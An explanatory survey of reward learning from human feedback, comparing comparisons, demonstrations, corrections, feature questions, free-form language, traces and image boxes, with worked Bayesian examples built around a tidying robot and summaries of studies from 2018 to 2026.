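Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) find in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. They also characterize what demonstrations, comparisons and other sources of data leave undetermined about the reward function.

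*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a learner given unlimited comparisons of trajectories will find a reward function that orders them correctly. That order is enough to choose the best trajectory from a fixed list, but not to decide whether a shortcut is worth a small chance of a broken vase, because that depends on how much worse the bad outcome is.

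A person who makes mistakes can reveal more here than one who never does. If an owner's β is known to be 1 and she prefers A to B in 73 per cent of many repeated comparisons, the formula implies a margin of about 1. An owner who always prefers A reveals only that the margin is positive. The estimate of 1 is valid only if the first owner's mistakes follow the formula.

### Do other kinds of feedback rule out more?

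In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare four types of feedback by how much ambiguity they leave about the reward. In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the right answer looks for a small set of examples that conveys it. Larian and colleagues assume a linear reward and a perfectly rational teacher, so each piece of feedback rules out some reward weights completely. They measure ambiguity as the volume of weight vectors of length at most 1 that are consistent with all the feedback.

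Their first three propositions concern unlimited feedback of a single type. Comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. The reasons are fairly simple:

- Demonstrations show that the best trajectories beat the alternatives, but they don't put two mediocre trajectories in order.
- Corrections only compare trajectories that start from the same state.
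- An emergency stop compares a trajectory with a halted version of itself, so it only involves features that occur along that trajectory.

Comparisons can order any two trajectories, so a complete set of them contains everything the other types of feedback could reveal. It follows almost immediately that comparisons leave no more ambiguity than the other types do. The proofs that they leave strictly less assume that some correct ordering doesn't follow from the other type's constraints, which is close to assuming the result. The printed definitions of corrections and stops also omit a condition the argument needs, that the corrected or halted trajectory is the better one.

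The propositions don't give the number of comparisons needed. Larian and colleagues drew 1 to 20 random queries in one small grid world with two features, repeating each draw 100 times. Demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every number of queries, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. A single demonstration narrowed the possible weights to a thin wedge, because it contrasts the chosen action with every alternative in each state along the way. A ten-step demonstration with four possible actions per step yields up to 30 constraints, while a comparison yields one.

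Comparisons came close to demonstrations at budgets of 15 or more queries. Larian and colleagues write that comparisons overtake demonstrations as the budget grows, but their measured volumes don't show this within 20 queries.

Jeon and colleagues did see comparisons catch up in 2020, in larger simulated grid worlds. Demonstrations narrowed the reward quickly and then levelled off, while comparisons started more slowly but eventually narrowed it further. Their learner chose its queries to be informative instead of drawing them at random, which may explain why ten rounds were enough. Using both types gave lower regret than demonstrations alone, and took fewer rounds than comparisons alone. (Regret is the reward an agent loses by acting on what it has learned instead of on the true reward.)

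Larian and colleagues also prove a theorem that covers the case of the quiet, careful robot. If two features never vary separately in one environment but do in a second, then some wrong reward function fits all possible feedback from the first environment and contradicts some feedback from the second. The proof constructs this function by adding to the true weights a vector at right angles to every feature difference available in the first environment, which changes no answer there. For the tidying robot, the second environment might be a flat with thick carpets, where careless movements are quiet too. If the owner moves there, answering more questions in the old flat beforehand won't ensure that the robot handles her glasses carefully.

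This suggests that a teacher should choose environments as well as questions. Larian and colleagues developed an algorithm that first picks a set of environments that together expose all the available constraints, then picks feedback within them. They tested it on 50 simple grid worlds and 50 mazes with lava, holding out ten of each for evaluation, and compared it with random queries under the same budget.

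Their algorithm brought regret on the held-out environments to zero in the grid worlds and close to zero in the mazes, while random querying left more. In an appendix, emergency stops have a mean regret of 0.188 in the mazes, against zero for the other three types of feedback. But with random queries in the mazes, stops did better than comparisons. Stops tended to happen just before the agent entered the lava, by far the most heavily weighted feature, whereas two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it.

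All of this feedback was simulated and free of mistakes. The algorithm also needs a teacher who knows the true weights and how every training environment works, so an ordinary owner couldn't use it in its current form. The results are better evidence of how much information each type of feedback could carry than of how much people would convey.

### Why whole-trajectory judgements are still the norm

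Demonstrations work better when feedback is scarce, but most feedback for language models consists of comparisons. Metz and colleagues observe in their taxonomy that commercial chat systems often let users give only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two answers. These clicks are easy to collect and translate.

A person can also judge a whole trajectory without being able to do the task herself. Metz and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that judging a trajectory takes fewer interactions than judging every step. In their work, one rating covers a whole segment of up to 50 steps.

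The case for comparisons over ratings is weaker. People may not find it easier to compare two things than to score one, although researchers widely assume they do. Kharyal and colleagues suggest that ratings may be less demanding, and in the experiment by Koppol and colleagues, labels were among the easiest kinds of feedback to give while comparisons were not.

To use a remark about the glasses, a robot needs a feature that represents care with glasses, and it has to connect the owner's words to that feature. The robot can learn from comparisons without either, because a neural network can learn its own features from the clips and the answers.

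## How does a statement about known features become reward?

The owner of the tidying robot preferred a careful, slow, quiet clip, (1, 0, 1), to a careless, fast, loud one, (0, 1, 0). The robot couldn't tell from her choice whether the glasses or the quiet mattered to her. If the robot has a feature for care and can match her word "care" to that feature, it can ask her which feature mattered most.

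Suppose she says "care". The robot assumes that she names the right feature with probability 0.9 and each of the two wrong ones with probability 0.05. Another Bayesian update gives:

| She cares only about | Belief after the comparison | Probability of saying "care" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses | 0.468 | 0.90 | 0.941 |
| Speed | 0.063 | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| Quiet | 0.468 | 0.05 | 0.052 |

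The question works even if care and quiet go together in every clip, because the robot doesn't have to show her a clip that is careful but loud.

But the feature that mattered most may not be the only one that mattered. An owner who weighs care and quiet equally might say "care" about half the time. A robot that considers only the three hypotheses in the table would then conclude that she doesn't mind noise.

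### Asking for the reason behind a choice

The 0.9 in the example is an arbitrary number. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, instead derive the probability of each answer from the reward weights. They worked with a simulated self-driving car whose linear reward had seven features, including its speed and its distance from other cars. The system shows a person two clips, asks which she prefers, and then asks which feature was most responsible for the difference. If she chooses clip c and names feature f, the belief b over the weights w changes by Bayes' rule:

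b′(w) ∝ b(w) · P(c | w) · P(f | w)

P(c | w) is the Bradley-Terry formula. P(f | w) has a similar shape, with its own rationality coefficient β_F:

P(f | w) = exp(β_F |w_f ΔΦ_f|) / Σ exp(β_F |wᵢ ΔΦᵢ|)

ΔΦ_f is the difference between the two clips in feature f, and the sum runs over all the features. So a person is likely to name a feature if they care about it and the clips differ in it. In the glasses example, the clips differ by 1 in every feature, so an owner who cares only about the glasses says "care" with probability exp(β_F) / [exp(β_F) + 2]. This equals 0.9 when β_F is about 2.9.

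The main formula in the paper takes the absolute value of ΔΦ_f but not of the weight, so it underestimates how often people name features they dislike. For example, the owner has weights of 0.6 on items put away and −0.8 on minutes of noise, and she compares two clips that differ by one item and two minutes. Noise changes the reward by 1.6 and tidying changes it by 0.6, so at β_F = 1 she should name noise 73 per cent of the time, but the printed formula gives 10 per cent. When Basu and colleagues estimate β_F from data, they take the absolute value of the product of the weight and ΔΦ_f, which is presumably what they meant throughout.

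Because of the absolute value, the system can't infer from "noise mattered most" whether she likes noise. It infers that from her choice between the clips. Basu and colleagues also treat the two answers as independent given the weights, so their model allows a person to pick the wrong clip and still name the right feature.

The system chooses questions by how much belief the answer should remove on average. An answer removes a lot of belief from any weights that made it unlikely, and the expected amount removed is 1 − Σ P(a)², where P(a) is the system's current predicted probability of answer a. The score is highest when there are many equally likely answers. With two clips and seven features there are 14 possible answers, so the maximum score is 1 − 1/14, or about 0.93. The weakness of this measure is that two identical clips also reach the maximum, since the person could only answer at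 random and the system would learn nothing from her answer.

Basu and colleagues ran simulations with 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 questions each. Adding the feature question raised the probability of the true weights and lowered regret, both when the simulated people never made mistakes and when their answers were noisy. In a pilot study, real people compared clips more reliably when a feature question came with the comparison (an estimated β of 5.65, against 1.6 without it), perhaps partly because the algorithm then picks pairs that differ in only a few features. Basu and colleagues gave the noisy simulated people matching levels of reliability, so those simulations don't show how much of the gain came from the feature answers themselves.

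Letting simulated people answer "I don't know" to the feature question also helped. In one test, it raised the final probability of the true weights from 0.012 to 0.016. But when the algorithm also predicted these skips while choosing its questions, the probability fell to 0.003. Basu and colleagues suspect that the measure of removed belief is responsible, but they did not establish the cause.

Ten students with at least a year of driving experience then each answered 20 questions with feature follow-ups and 20 without, and compared the two resulting cars in ten new environments. They chose the car trained with feature questions 74 per cent of the time. Each question with a follow-up collects two answers, so the feature questions improved results per pair of clips, but not necessarily per minute of a person's time.

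### What silence about a feature means

Someone who says that she chose a clip for its care has also left out speed and quiet. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, use both the features a person mentions and the ones she doesn't. Their main task is picking mushrooms, and they assume that the reward for a mushroom a is a weighted sum of separate rewards for its features:

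R(a) = θ₁R₁(a₁) + θ₂R₂(a₂) + … + θₙRₙ(aₙ)

Here a₁ might be the mushroom's colour, R₁ the reward for each colour, and θ₁ the weight on colour. This is in principle more flexible than w · Φ with raw measurements, because R₁ could peak at a middle value, such as the owner's preferred distance of half a metre from the vases. But it can't represent a reward that depends on a combination of features.

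The person first says which of two mushrooms she prefers, then answers questions such as whether she prefers the colour of mushroom A or mushroom B. Training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

L = (1 − λ) L_whole + λ L_feature

L_whole is the sum of −ln P over her choices between whole mushrooms, where P is the Bradley-Terry probability that the model gave to each choice. L_feature is the same sum over her choices between colours, shapes and so on, with P calculated from the reward for that feature alone. A choice that the model gave a probability of 73 per cent adds 0.31 to the loss, and one that it gave 27 per cent adds 1.31. Peng and colleagues found that weighting the two losses equally (λ = 0.5) worked best.

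They also ask which features mattered for the choice, and infer that the others did not. The learner then swaps the values of the unmentioned features between the two options and keeps the person's preference. In the glasses example, "I prefer the first, because it's careful" becomes four comparisons:

- (1, 0, 1) over (0, 1, 0), which is her actual answer
- (1, 1, 1) over (0, 0, 0), with speed swapped
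- (1, 0, 0) over (0, 1, 1), with quiet swapped
- (1, 1, 0) over (0, 0, 1), with both swapped

If the learner starts with equal beliefs and β = 2, the four comparisons together give a posterior of 0.965 for the glasses and 0.018 each for speed and quiet. The learner is more confident than after the direct question, but partly because it counts one remark as four independent answers. If the owner forgot to mention quiet, the two comparisons in which quiet was swapped may be wrong.

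A person's silence about a feature can also be read broadly or narrowly. If she doesn't mention smell, she may not care about smell at all, or the difference between the two smells she saw may just not have affected her choice. Peng and colleagues use the narrow reading, so the learner swaps those two smells but never inserts a third.

In simulations with six features, the full method needed fewer examples than learning from comparisons alone, and the advantage was largest when only one feature affected the reward. The full method also did better on a flight-booking task, where real people provided the descriptions and the language model GPT-4 turned them into lists of relevant features.

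Peng and colleagues then tested the mushroom task on 36 people, with 12 in each of three groups. The full method again learned most accurately. Compared with participants who only compared mushrooms, those who compared every feature separately found it harder to describe their preferences, were more frustrated, and took longer. Those who also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in difficulty, frustration or time. This is odd because, according to the study's description, they did everything the feature-comparison group did. With groups this small, the lack of a significant increase is weak evidence that writing descriptions adds no burden.

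Swapping features requires options that the learner can edit one feature at a time. Peng and colleagues note that this is difficult with text, where nobody can directly exchange the toxicity of two answers. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids editing. A neural network encodes each clip as a vector, and a language model encodes the person's reason as another vector. The learner splits the clip's vector into a part that points in the same direction as the reason's vector and a remainder, and training pushes the learner to explain the preference with the first part.

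Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube always had the same colour within each task, and at test time they swapped the colours. On the picking task, a learner trained on comparisons alone predicted the right preference 54 per cent of the time. A version of the method by Peng and colleagues, adapted to work without listed features, reached 62 per cent, and the new method reached 82 per cent. The adapted version did better than the new method on one task, pulling, when the learner trained on four tasks together. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, the new method reached 78 per cent on picking. But software generated all the reasons in these tests, and the reasons were always relevant.

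### Setting a few weights at a time

People can also set the weights themselves, but they usually do this by watching what the agent does, and they stop when it looks right. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is designing a program that buys plane tickets. She would pay 5 dollars to avoid a layover and 3 dollars to avoid an overnight flight. At first she penalizes only price, and the program picks a cheap flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, and it picks the flight she wants. The program never wrongly picks an overnight flight while she is watching, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalize them.

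Earlier work on inverse reward design dealt with this by treating the designer's weights as evidence about behaviour in the situation she was looking at. If r* is the true reward, the probability that she settles on weights w is

P(w | r*) ∝ exp(β × the average true reward of the behaviour that w produces)

Two settings that produce the same behaviour are therefore equally likely, even if their numbers are very different. This keeps the learner from taking Alice's missing penalty literally, but it doesn't show what she thinks of overnight flights.

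Mindermann and colleagues add small questions that show how a person trades one feature against another. The system could fix the weight on stops at zero and offer Alice two settings of the weights on price and overnight travel. One setting would lead it to buy a 6-dollar overnight flight, and the other an 8-dollar daytime flight. Alice would prefer the 7-dollar flight she has already found to either of them, but her choice between the two would still show how she trades price against sleep.

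In a feature query, the designer sets the weights of one to three free features while the others stay fixed. The tidying robot's app could hold the weights on care and speed constant and give the owner a slider for noise, with a clip of the resulting cleaning at each position. The simulations used nine positions when one feature was free and three positions per feature when three were free, which gives 27 combinations.

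The system chooses the free features, and the values of the fixed ones, to maximize expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | r*)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is high when the system can't predict the answer. The second term subtracts the unpredictability that would remain if the system knew the true reward, which comes from the designer's own uncertainty. A question with identical options scores zero, but it gets the highest score under the measure Basu and colleagues used.

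Mindermann and colleagues tested their method on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on navigation in a grid with 20 objects. Over 20 questions, choosing the free features by information gain worked better than choosing them at random, and tuning the fixed weights helped further. The designers were simulated and followed the formula above with the same β that the learner assumed, so the results don't show how well real people would use the sliders.

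### Turning sentences into weights

In these methods, the system decides what to ask. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, let people write whatever they liked. Software splits each message into a sentiment, ζ, which is a number for how positive it sounds, and a vector f that records which features the message concerns. The learner then treats the sentiment as a noisy measurement of the weights on those features:

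ζ = f · w + noise

This is ordinary linear regression, with a Bayesian update after each message. Sumers and colleagues call "The light-blue squares are high valued" descriptive feedback, and f marks light-blue squares. "Keep it up excellent" is evaluative, so f counts the features of what the learner just did. "Top left would have been better" is imperative, so f counts the features of the objects in that corner. Only descriptive messages are feature-level in the sense of Metz and colleagues, but all three kinds provide evidence about the same weights.

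The software gave the message about light-blue squares a sentiment of +13. The learner begins with an estimate of 0 for each weight, with a variance of 25, and assumes that the noise has a variance of 0.5. Its new estimate for light-blue squares is

(13 / 0.5) / (1/25 + 1/0.5) = 26 / 2.04 ≈ 12.7

with a variance of about 0.49. One sentence nearly settles the question, and it also overshoots, since no object in the game was worth more than 10 points.

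Sumers and colleagues call this the literal learner. Their pragmatic learner also treats a message with no clear sentiment, such as "pink circles", as approval, with a sentiment of +15. After every message, it makes a second update with a sentiment of −30 for all the features the teacher didn't mention. Leaving a feature out therefore lowers its weight, whereas Peng and colleagues take the omission to mean that the feature made no difference to the choice. The third learner in the work by Sumers and colleagues was a neural network trained on conversations between people to predict the rewards directly.

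The conversations came from a game in which one player, the learner, steered a robot to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. The other player, the teacher, could see the values and sent messages after each of ten rounds. In 104 pairs of human players, 63 per cent of rounds included evaluative feedback, 34 per cent descriptive and 6 per cent imperative. Teachers mostly described features at first and moved to praise and criticism as the learner improved.

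Another 148 people then each taught one of the three artificial learners. The scores, as a percentage of the best possible, were:

| Learner | Average score over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The human learners could see their own scores, which gave them some extra help. When Sumers and colleagues replayed only the descriptive messages from the earlier games, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 and the literal one 40.6, so the pragmatic learner's added assumptions matter a great deal for statements about features. Whether those assumptions are sensible depends on the game. A player who has time to visit only one corner can reasonably assume that unmentioned objects are worth less, but a robot that applied the same rule at home would learn to assign low value to anything its owner took for granted and didn't mention.

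### When features interact

Suppose the owner likes the robot to move fast when its hands are empty and slowly when it is carrying glasses. No single weight on speed can represent this. If she says that speed is good while watching it fetch a duster, a linear learner will also favour speed when the robot is carrying glasses. Peng and colleagues acknowledge a more basic version of the problem, in which someone may prefer a football to a basketball but have no preference about size, colour or bounciness.

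*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people usually don't know whether the true reward is linear in the chosen features. A fairly small number of well-chosen comparisons can in principle determine a linear reward, but that guarantee doesn't apply to a nonlinear one.

The designer could add a feature for each combination, such as speed while carrying glasses. With 20 features there are 190 pairs. A computer can handle that many, but the owner's words become ambiguous, because "speed" could refer to speed itself or to any of its 19 combinations.

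Mindermann and colleagues found that a system can learn a complicated reward from simple questions. In one simulation, the true reward was quadratic, with hundreds of terms for interactions between features, but the system only asked designers to set weights in a linear reward. It still learned the quadratic reward well because it treated each answer as evidence about the behaviour the designer wanted, not as a statement of the true weights. Limiting the learner to linear rewards did more harm than limiting the questions, since a learner that wrongly assumed the true reward was linear became confident and had high regret.

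Linear rewards make it easier to choose good questions. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a linear reward for this reason, even though the true rewards in its tests may be non-linear.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate score for each feature instead of adding the features up. People compare two robot trajectories on dimensions that they name themselves, such as speed or carefulness. The reward model takes the name of a dimension as input and produces a score for that dimension alone, and the robot's policy learns to act on a list of target scores. Across four real and two simulated tasks, this did better than training on success labels or overall preferences by 38 percentage points. Users can also change the robot's behaviour later by changing the targets. But someone still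 has to choose those targets, and so decide how much speed to give up for care.

### When people misreport their reasons

These methods rely on people knowing what their choices depend on, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Basu and co-workers found in 2017 that people think they want a self-driving car to drive the way they do, but actually prefer one that drives more defensively.

Random mistakes are the easier problem. If the tidying robot's owner names the right feature only 60 per cent of the time, and each wrong one 20 per cent of the time, her answer should raise the robot's belief in the glasses to 0.726. A robot that assumes she is right 90 per cent of the time will overconfidently raise it to 0.941, but further answers should correct this. Basu and colleagues varied the reliability of simulated feature answers without telling the learner. Its results improved with reliability,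 from roughly those of comparisons alone when the answers were random to those of an ideal teacher when they were perfect.

Consistent misreporting is harder to deal with. Suppose the owner wants quiet but says "care" because it sounds more reasonable. If she says it a second time, the robot's belief that she cares about the glasses rises to 0.997. Her choices between clips can't contradict her, because care and quiet always occur together in the clips. Feature questions are most valuable when comparisons can't separate two explanations, but then comparisons can't expose a false answer either.

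The human studies offer limited reassurance. Peng and colleagues gave participants a reward function and trained them to calculate scores from it, and the teachers in Sumers and colleagues' game could see what every object was worth. Both experiments test whether people can communicate a reward they already know, but not whether they understand their own preferences. The drivers in Basu and colleagues' study had their own preferences, and they mostly preferred the car that had learned from their explanations. This suggests the explanations were useful on the whole, but the study had only ten participants.

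People may also give misleading answers because they weren't paying attention to everything. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give each feature its own rationality coefficient:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(Σ βᵢwᵢΦᵢ(A)) / [exp(Σ βᵢwᵢΦᵢ(A)) + exp(Σ βᵢwᵢΦᵢ(B))]

If βᵢ is 0, the person ignored feature i when she answered. The robot first looks for features that she handled inconsistently in her earlier demonstrations. It discards what it inferred about those features, keeps what it learned about the others, and assumes that features irrelevant to the task have weights near zero. It can also tell her which feature it is unsure about and ask her to focus on it.

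In the glasses example, the robot could ask the owner to compare the clips on care alone, which sets the coefficients to (2, 0, 0). If she cares about the glasses, she picks trajectory 1 with probability 0.881. If she cares only about speed or quiet, she has no reason to prefer either clip and picks at random. If the robot starts with equal beliefs about the three possibilities and she picks trajectory 1, the probability that she cares about the glasses becomes 0.468, and each of the others becomes 0.266. A single comparison now separates care from quiet, provided she can ignore the noise.

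In simulations, discarding the unreliable inferences improved the learned behaviour by an average of 13 per cent after five questions. Merker and colleagues then tested both ideas on 12 people who taught a simulated robot to carry coffee. Correcting the robot's starting beliefs and naming the uncertain feature each led to significantly better rewards, and doing both worked better still. Naming the feature also reduced participants' workload. However, the researchers told participants what the robot should care about, and told the robot which features earlier teaching had neglected.

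Focusing on one feature also has a drawback. In the simulations, when only one feature had been neglected, performance with these instructions rose at first and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the rest. Some participants had similar complaints. One didn't know how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to do the balancing herself.

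### When a statement holds only sometimes

"Keep away from the stove" matters only when the stove is hot. A learner with a single weight on distance from the stove will either take unnecessary detours when it is cold or come too close when it is hot. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue in *Context Matters* that the person's preference for safety is the same in both cases, but how much distance matters for safety changes.

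They replace each feature φᵢ with a calibrated version, φ′ᵢ, that also depends on the rest of the state s. With a linear reward, this gives

R(s) = Σ wᵢ φ′ᵢ(φᵢ(s), s)

The calibrated feature should give every distance the same value when the stove is off and distinguish near from far when it is on. The weight wᵢ still represents how much the person cares about staying away from hot things compared with everything else.

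To learn φ′ᵢ, the robot shows a person two states and asks in which one the robot better respects one feature, such as distance from the stove. She can also answer that they are equal, which is correct whenever the stove is off in both. She judges only that feature, rather than which state she prefers overall.

In simulated kitchen and desk tasks, this method needed about a tenth as many preference questions as learners that had to learn the effects of context from general preferences. The comparison covers only the questions asked after an initial training stage, in which the robot learned its calibrated features. Twelve people also taught the robot in person, and they differed in how they wanted context to affect its behaviour, so a designer couldn't build in one set of answers for everyone.

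Calibrated features handle one kind of interaction, between a feature and the circumstances that make it important. A linear reward still adds the features up. The state must also include the relevant circumstance, as it had to include the season for the remark about the yellow tablecloth.

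## What if the learner does not know the feature the person means?

The methods described so far start from a list of features, but the owner may care about a feature that isn't on it. Suppose the tidying robot carries a mug of coffee over her laptop and she says, "Not so close to the laptop."

Many robots have no variable for that distance. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes a seven-jointed arm whose full state takes 97 numbers: 7 joint angles, 21 coordinates for the joints, 6 coordinates for nearby objects and 63 numbers for how the joints are turned. None of these is the distance from the laptop, which has to be computed from several of them. Until somebody supplies the function that does this, the robot has no feature to connect the owner's remark to. Finding the distance is even harder for a robot that works from camera images, because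 the laptop fills different pixels whenever it or the camera moves.

### How a correction changes the wrong weight

The robot may simply ignore a remark it can't place, but it doesn't ignore a push. With a linear reward, a common method moves the weights in the direction in which the push changed the features:

new w = old w + α [Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ)]

τ is the trajectory the robot had planned, τ_H is the same trajectory bent to fit the push, and α sets the size of the step. (Bobu and colleagues' formula has a minus sign, which suits features that count as costs.)

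Suppose the robot knows only two features, the mug's height above the table and its tilt. The owner pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop, and happens to lower it a little as well. Her push reduces the height feature by 0.5 over the whole movement and raises the tilt feature by 0.1. With α = 0.2, updating both weights would lower the weight on height by 0.1 and raise the weight on tilt by 0.02. Bobu and colleagues update only the weight of the feature that changed most, in this case height, because earlier research found that people more easily correct one feature at a time. The robot learns that its owner likes mugs carried low, so next time it may carry the mug over the laptop again, at a lower height.

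Their robot tries to detect this before it happens. It estimates the rationality coefficient β from the push and treats a low value as a sign that its features can't explain what the person did. If β is below a set threshold, the robot asks her to teach it a new feature before changing any weights. This check can fail, because a clumsy push can also produce a low β, and a known feature that changes along with the missing one, as height did here, can keep β high.

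### Guiding the robot along the missing feature

The owner teaches the feature by giving what Bobu and colleagues call feature traces. She places the robot's hand directly above the laptop, where closeness is highest, and guides it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in other directions and from other heights. The method assumes that closeness falls steadily along each trace, from about 1 to about 0, so she doesn't have to give values for the points in between.

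A neural network then learns to map the robot's raw state to a value for closeness. It trains on pairs of states from the same trace, where the earlier state should get the higher value. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each ordering, with feature values in place of rewards.

Traces in the experiments had 39 states on average, and a trace of that length gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs. But these pairs only compare states within the same trace, so the network could give the start of one trace a value of 0.9 and the start of another 0.5, although both are right above the laptop. Bobu and colleagues therefore add pairs of starting states and pairs of final states from different traces, labeled as ties. Ten traces give 90 ties and about 7,400 ordered pairs, so the ties get extra weight in training.

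The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then returns to the push it couldn't explain. This time closeness to the laptop is the feature that changed most, so the robot lowers that feature's weight below zero and leaves the weight on height unchanged. The robot learns that closeness is bad from the push, since the traces only define the feature.

An expert taught the arm six features this way, and Bobu and colleagues compared the learned features with the true ones at 10,000 positions, many of them far from any trace. The network learned most of the features well, including the distances from a table and a laptop. It learned only the rough shape of the hardest feature, which penalized passing between two objects, partly because it was given irrelevant inputs. When it received only the positions of the hand and the two objects, nine numbers instead of 27, it learned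 the finer structure too.

The main comparison was with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot already knew two features and lacked a third. At every amount of data, up to ten traces or ten demonstrations, the rewards built from traces were closer to the true reward, even though the demonstrations were longer. A demonstration has to convey both what matters and how to balance it, and it mostly stays in good states, while a trace also covers bad ones.

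Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. Their features were much closer in quality to the expert's than to an untrained network's, and rewards built from them still beat rewards learned from expert demonstrations. However, all the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach, whereas an owner who interrupts the robot has to work out for herself what it is missing. Bobu and colleagues also doubt that people could give traces for something as abstract as comfort.

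### Marking what matters in an image

Someone who can't move the robot's arm can still point out the relevant parts of a picture. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) combined good-or-bad judgements of an agent's actions with boxes that trainers drew around the relevant parts of the screen.

The agent uses a network to estimate how much reward will follow each possible action, rather than learning a separate reward model. It learns from both the game's score and the trainer's feedback. If the trainer calls an action good, training closes the gap between that action's estimate and the highest one. If she calls the action with the highest estimate bad, training pushes its estimate below the next best by a set margin.

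Training uses the boxes in two ways. First, software makes several copies of each judged image and blurs everything outside the boxes by different amounts. (The printed formula blurs the marked parts, but the text and pictures show the opposite.) The trainer's judgement applies to every copy, so it provides several training examples. Second, an added term penalizes the network when its estimates for the original and a blurred copy differ. If the estimate for braking is 5.0 in the original and 4.2 in a blurred copy, the difference of 0.8 goes into the penalty. This gradually teaches the network not to rely on the background.

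Guan and colleagues tested this on a simple taxi game and four Atari games, mostly with software that imitated a trainer. In the taxi game and in Pong, the agent came close to the best possible play with 35 per cent less experience and feedback than agents that received only judgements. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than those agents. Blurring whole images or cropping them at random didn't help and sometimes hurt, which suggests that the gain came from knowing where to blur. Another approach, training the agent's attention to match the trainer's boxes, failed in all five games.

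Human trainers also taught the agent a driving game for up to 30 minutes per run. They gave an average of 2,026 judgements with boxes and 2,405 without. The boxes took little extra time because an object detector had already outlined every car and lane, so trainers only had to deselect the irrelevant ones. The agent trained with boxes learned clearly better in the same time, although each method had only three runs.

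A box around the laptop doesn't define closeness to it, so the network still has to learn from the judgements of good and bad that distance from the laptop matters. If the owner forgets to mark a cable hanging off the table, the robot learns in training that the cable makes no difference.

### Finding a feature in comparisons alone

Traces and boxes both require someone to know what the robot is missing. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, tried to fill the gap from ordinary comparisons. They added one unknown feature to a linear reward:

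r(s) = w · φ(s) + v h(s)

φ is the designer's list of features, h is a small neural network and v is its weight. In their driving simulation, the list covered staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding collisions. Training adjusts w, v and the network together, so that the trajectories a person chose get a higher reward than the ones she rejected.

Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of trajectories, chosen by an algorithm that used only the listed features. Seventy of these pairs were used to train the networks and 30 to pick the best ones. As a test, every driver then compared the same 75 additional pairs. The extra feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2 to 21 per cent. Rewards learned from the listed features alone led to almost the same driving for nearly everyone, while adding the extra feature made the driving vary from person to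 person.

The exception was the driver whose choices the listed features already predicted best. The extra feature did not improve accuracy for this driver, and the resulting reward was the only one that did not produce safe driving. The network that supplies the extra feature can change how the car drives even when the listed features already explain the person's choices.

The learned features are also hard to name. For one driver, the network's output was high when the car drove straight, kept its distance and stayed on the road, and highest just to the left of the other car. The output didn't show whether the driver wanted to be in front or behind, because Katz and colleagues had given the network only the distance between the cars. When they added an input that showed whether the gap was growing, the output was higher for being in front. The inputs therefore limit which features a learner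 can discover. When a learned feature mixes distance with other things, as this one does, a later remark such as "keep your distance" matches only part of it.

### Having a language model read the sentence

The owner named the missing feature at the start, when she said "laptop". Much recent research uses a language model to turn such a sentence into something the learner can use. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), the language model produces a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks each component of the state as relevant or irrelevant.

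Their robot hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. Its state has 19 components, for the position and rotation of its hand and the positions of the other three. Given "Stay away from the laptop", the language model should keep the positions of the hand and the laptop and mask the rest. The robot then learns a reward from demonstrations, with an added penalty:

L = L_demo + λ Σ |r(s with component j disturbed) − r(s)|

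L_demo measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations. The sum covers every state in the demonstrations and every component that the mask marks as irrelevant. If adding random noise to the table's height changes the reward from 2.0 to 1.4, the sum grows by 0.6. Like Guan and colleagues' blurring, this penalty teaches the network to ignore part of its input without deleting it. Deleting masked components worked worse when the language model made mistakes, because the learner could not recover what a wrong mask had removed.

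In simulation, a learner that received the same sentences but no masks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do equally well. On a real robot arm, regret was 45 per cent lower with the masks than without them, and would have been 59 per cent lower with perfect masks.

People don't always finish their sentences, so Hwang and colleagues also tested remarks like "Stay away" and "Table". A second language model compares the person's demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration curves around the laptop, the model expands "Stay away" to "Stay away from the laptop". Its suggestions included the right one 76 per cent of the time. The accuracy of the resulting masks was:

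| Instruction | Marked components that were relevant | Relevant components that got marked |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Clarified | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| Clear | 78.9% | 100% |

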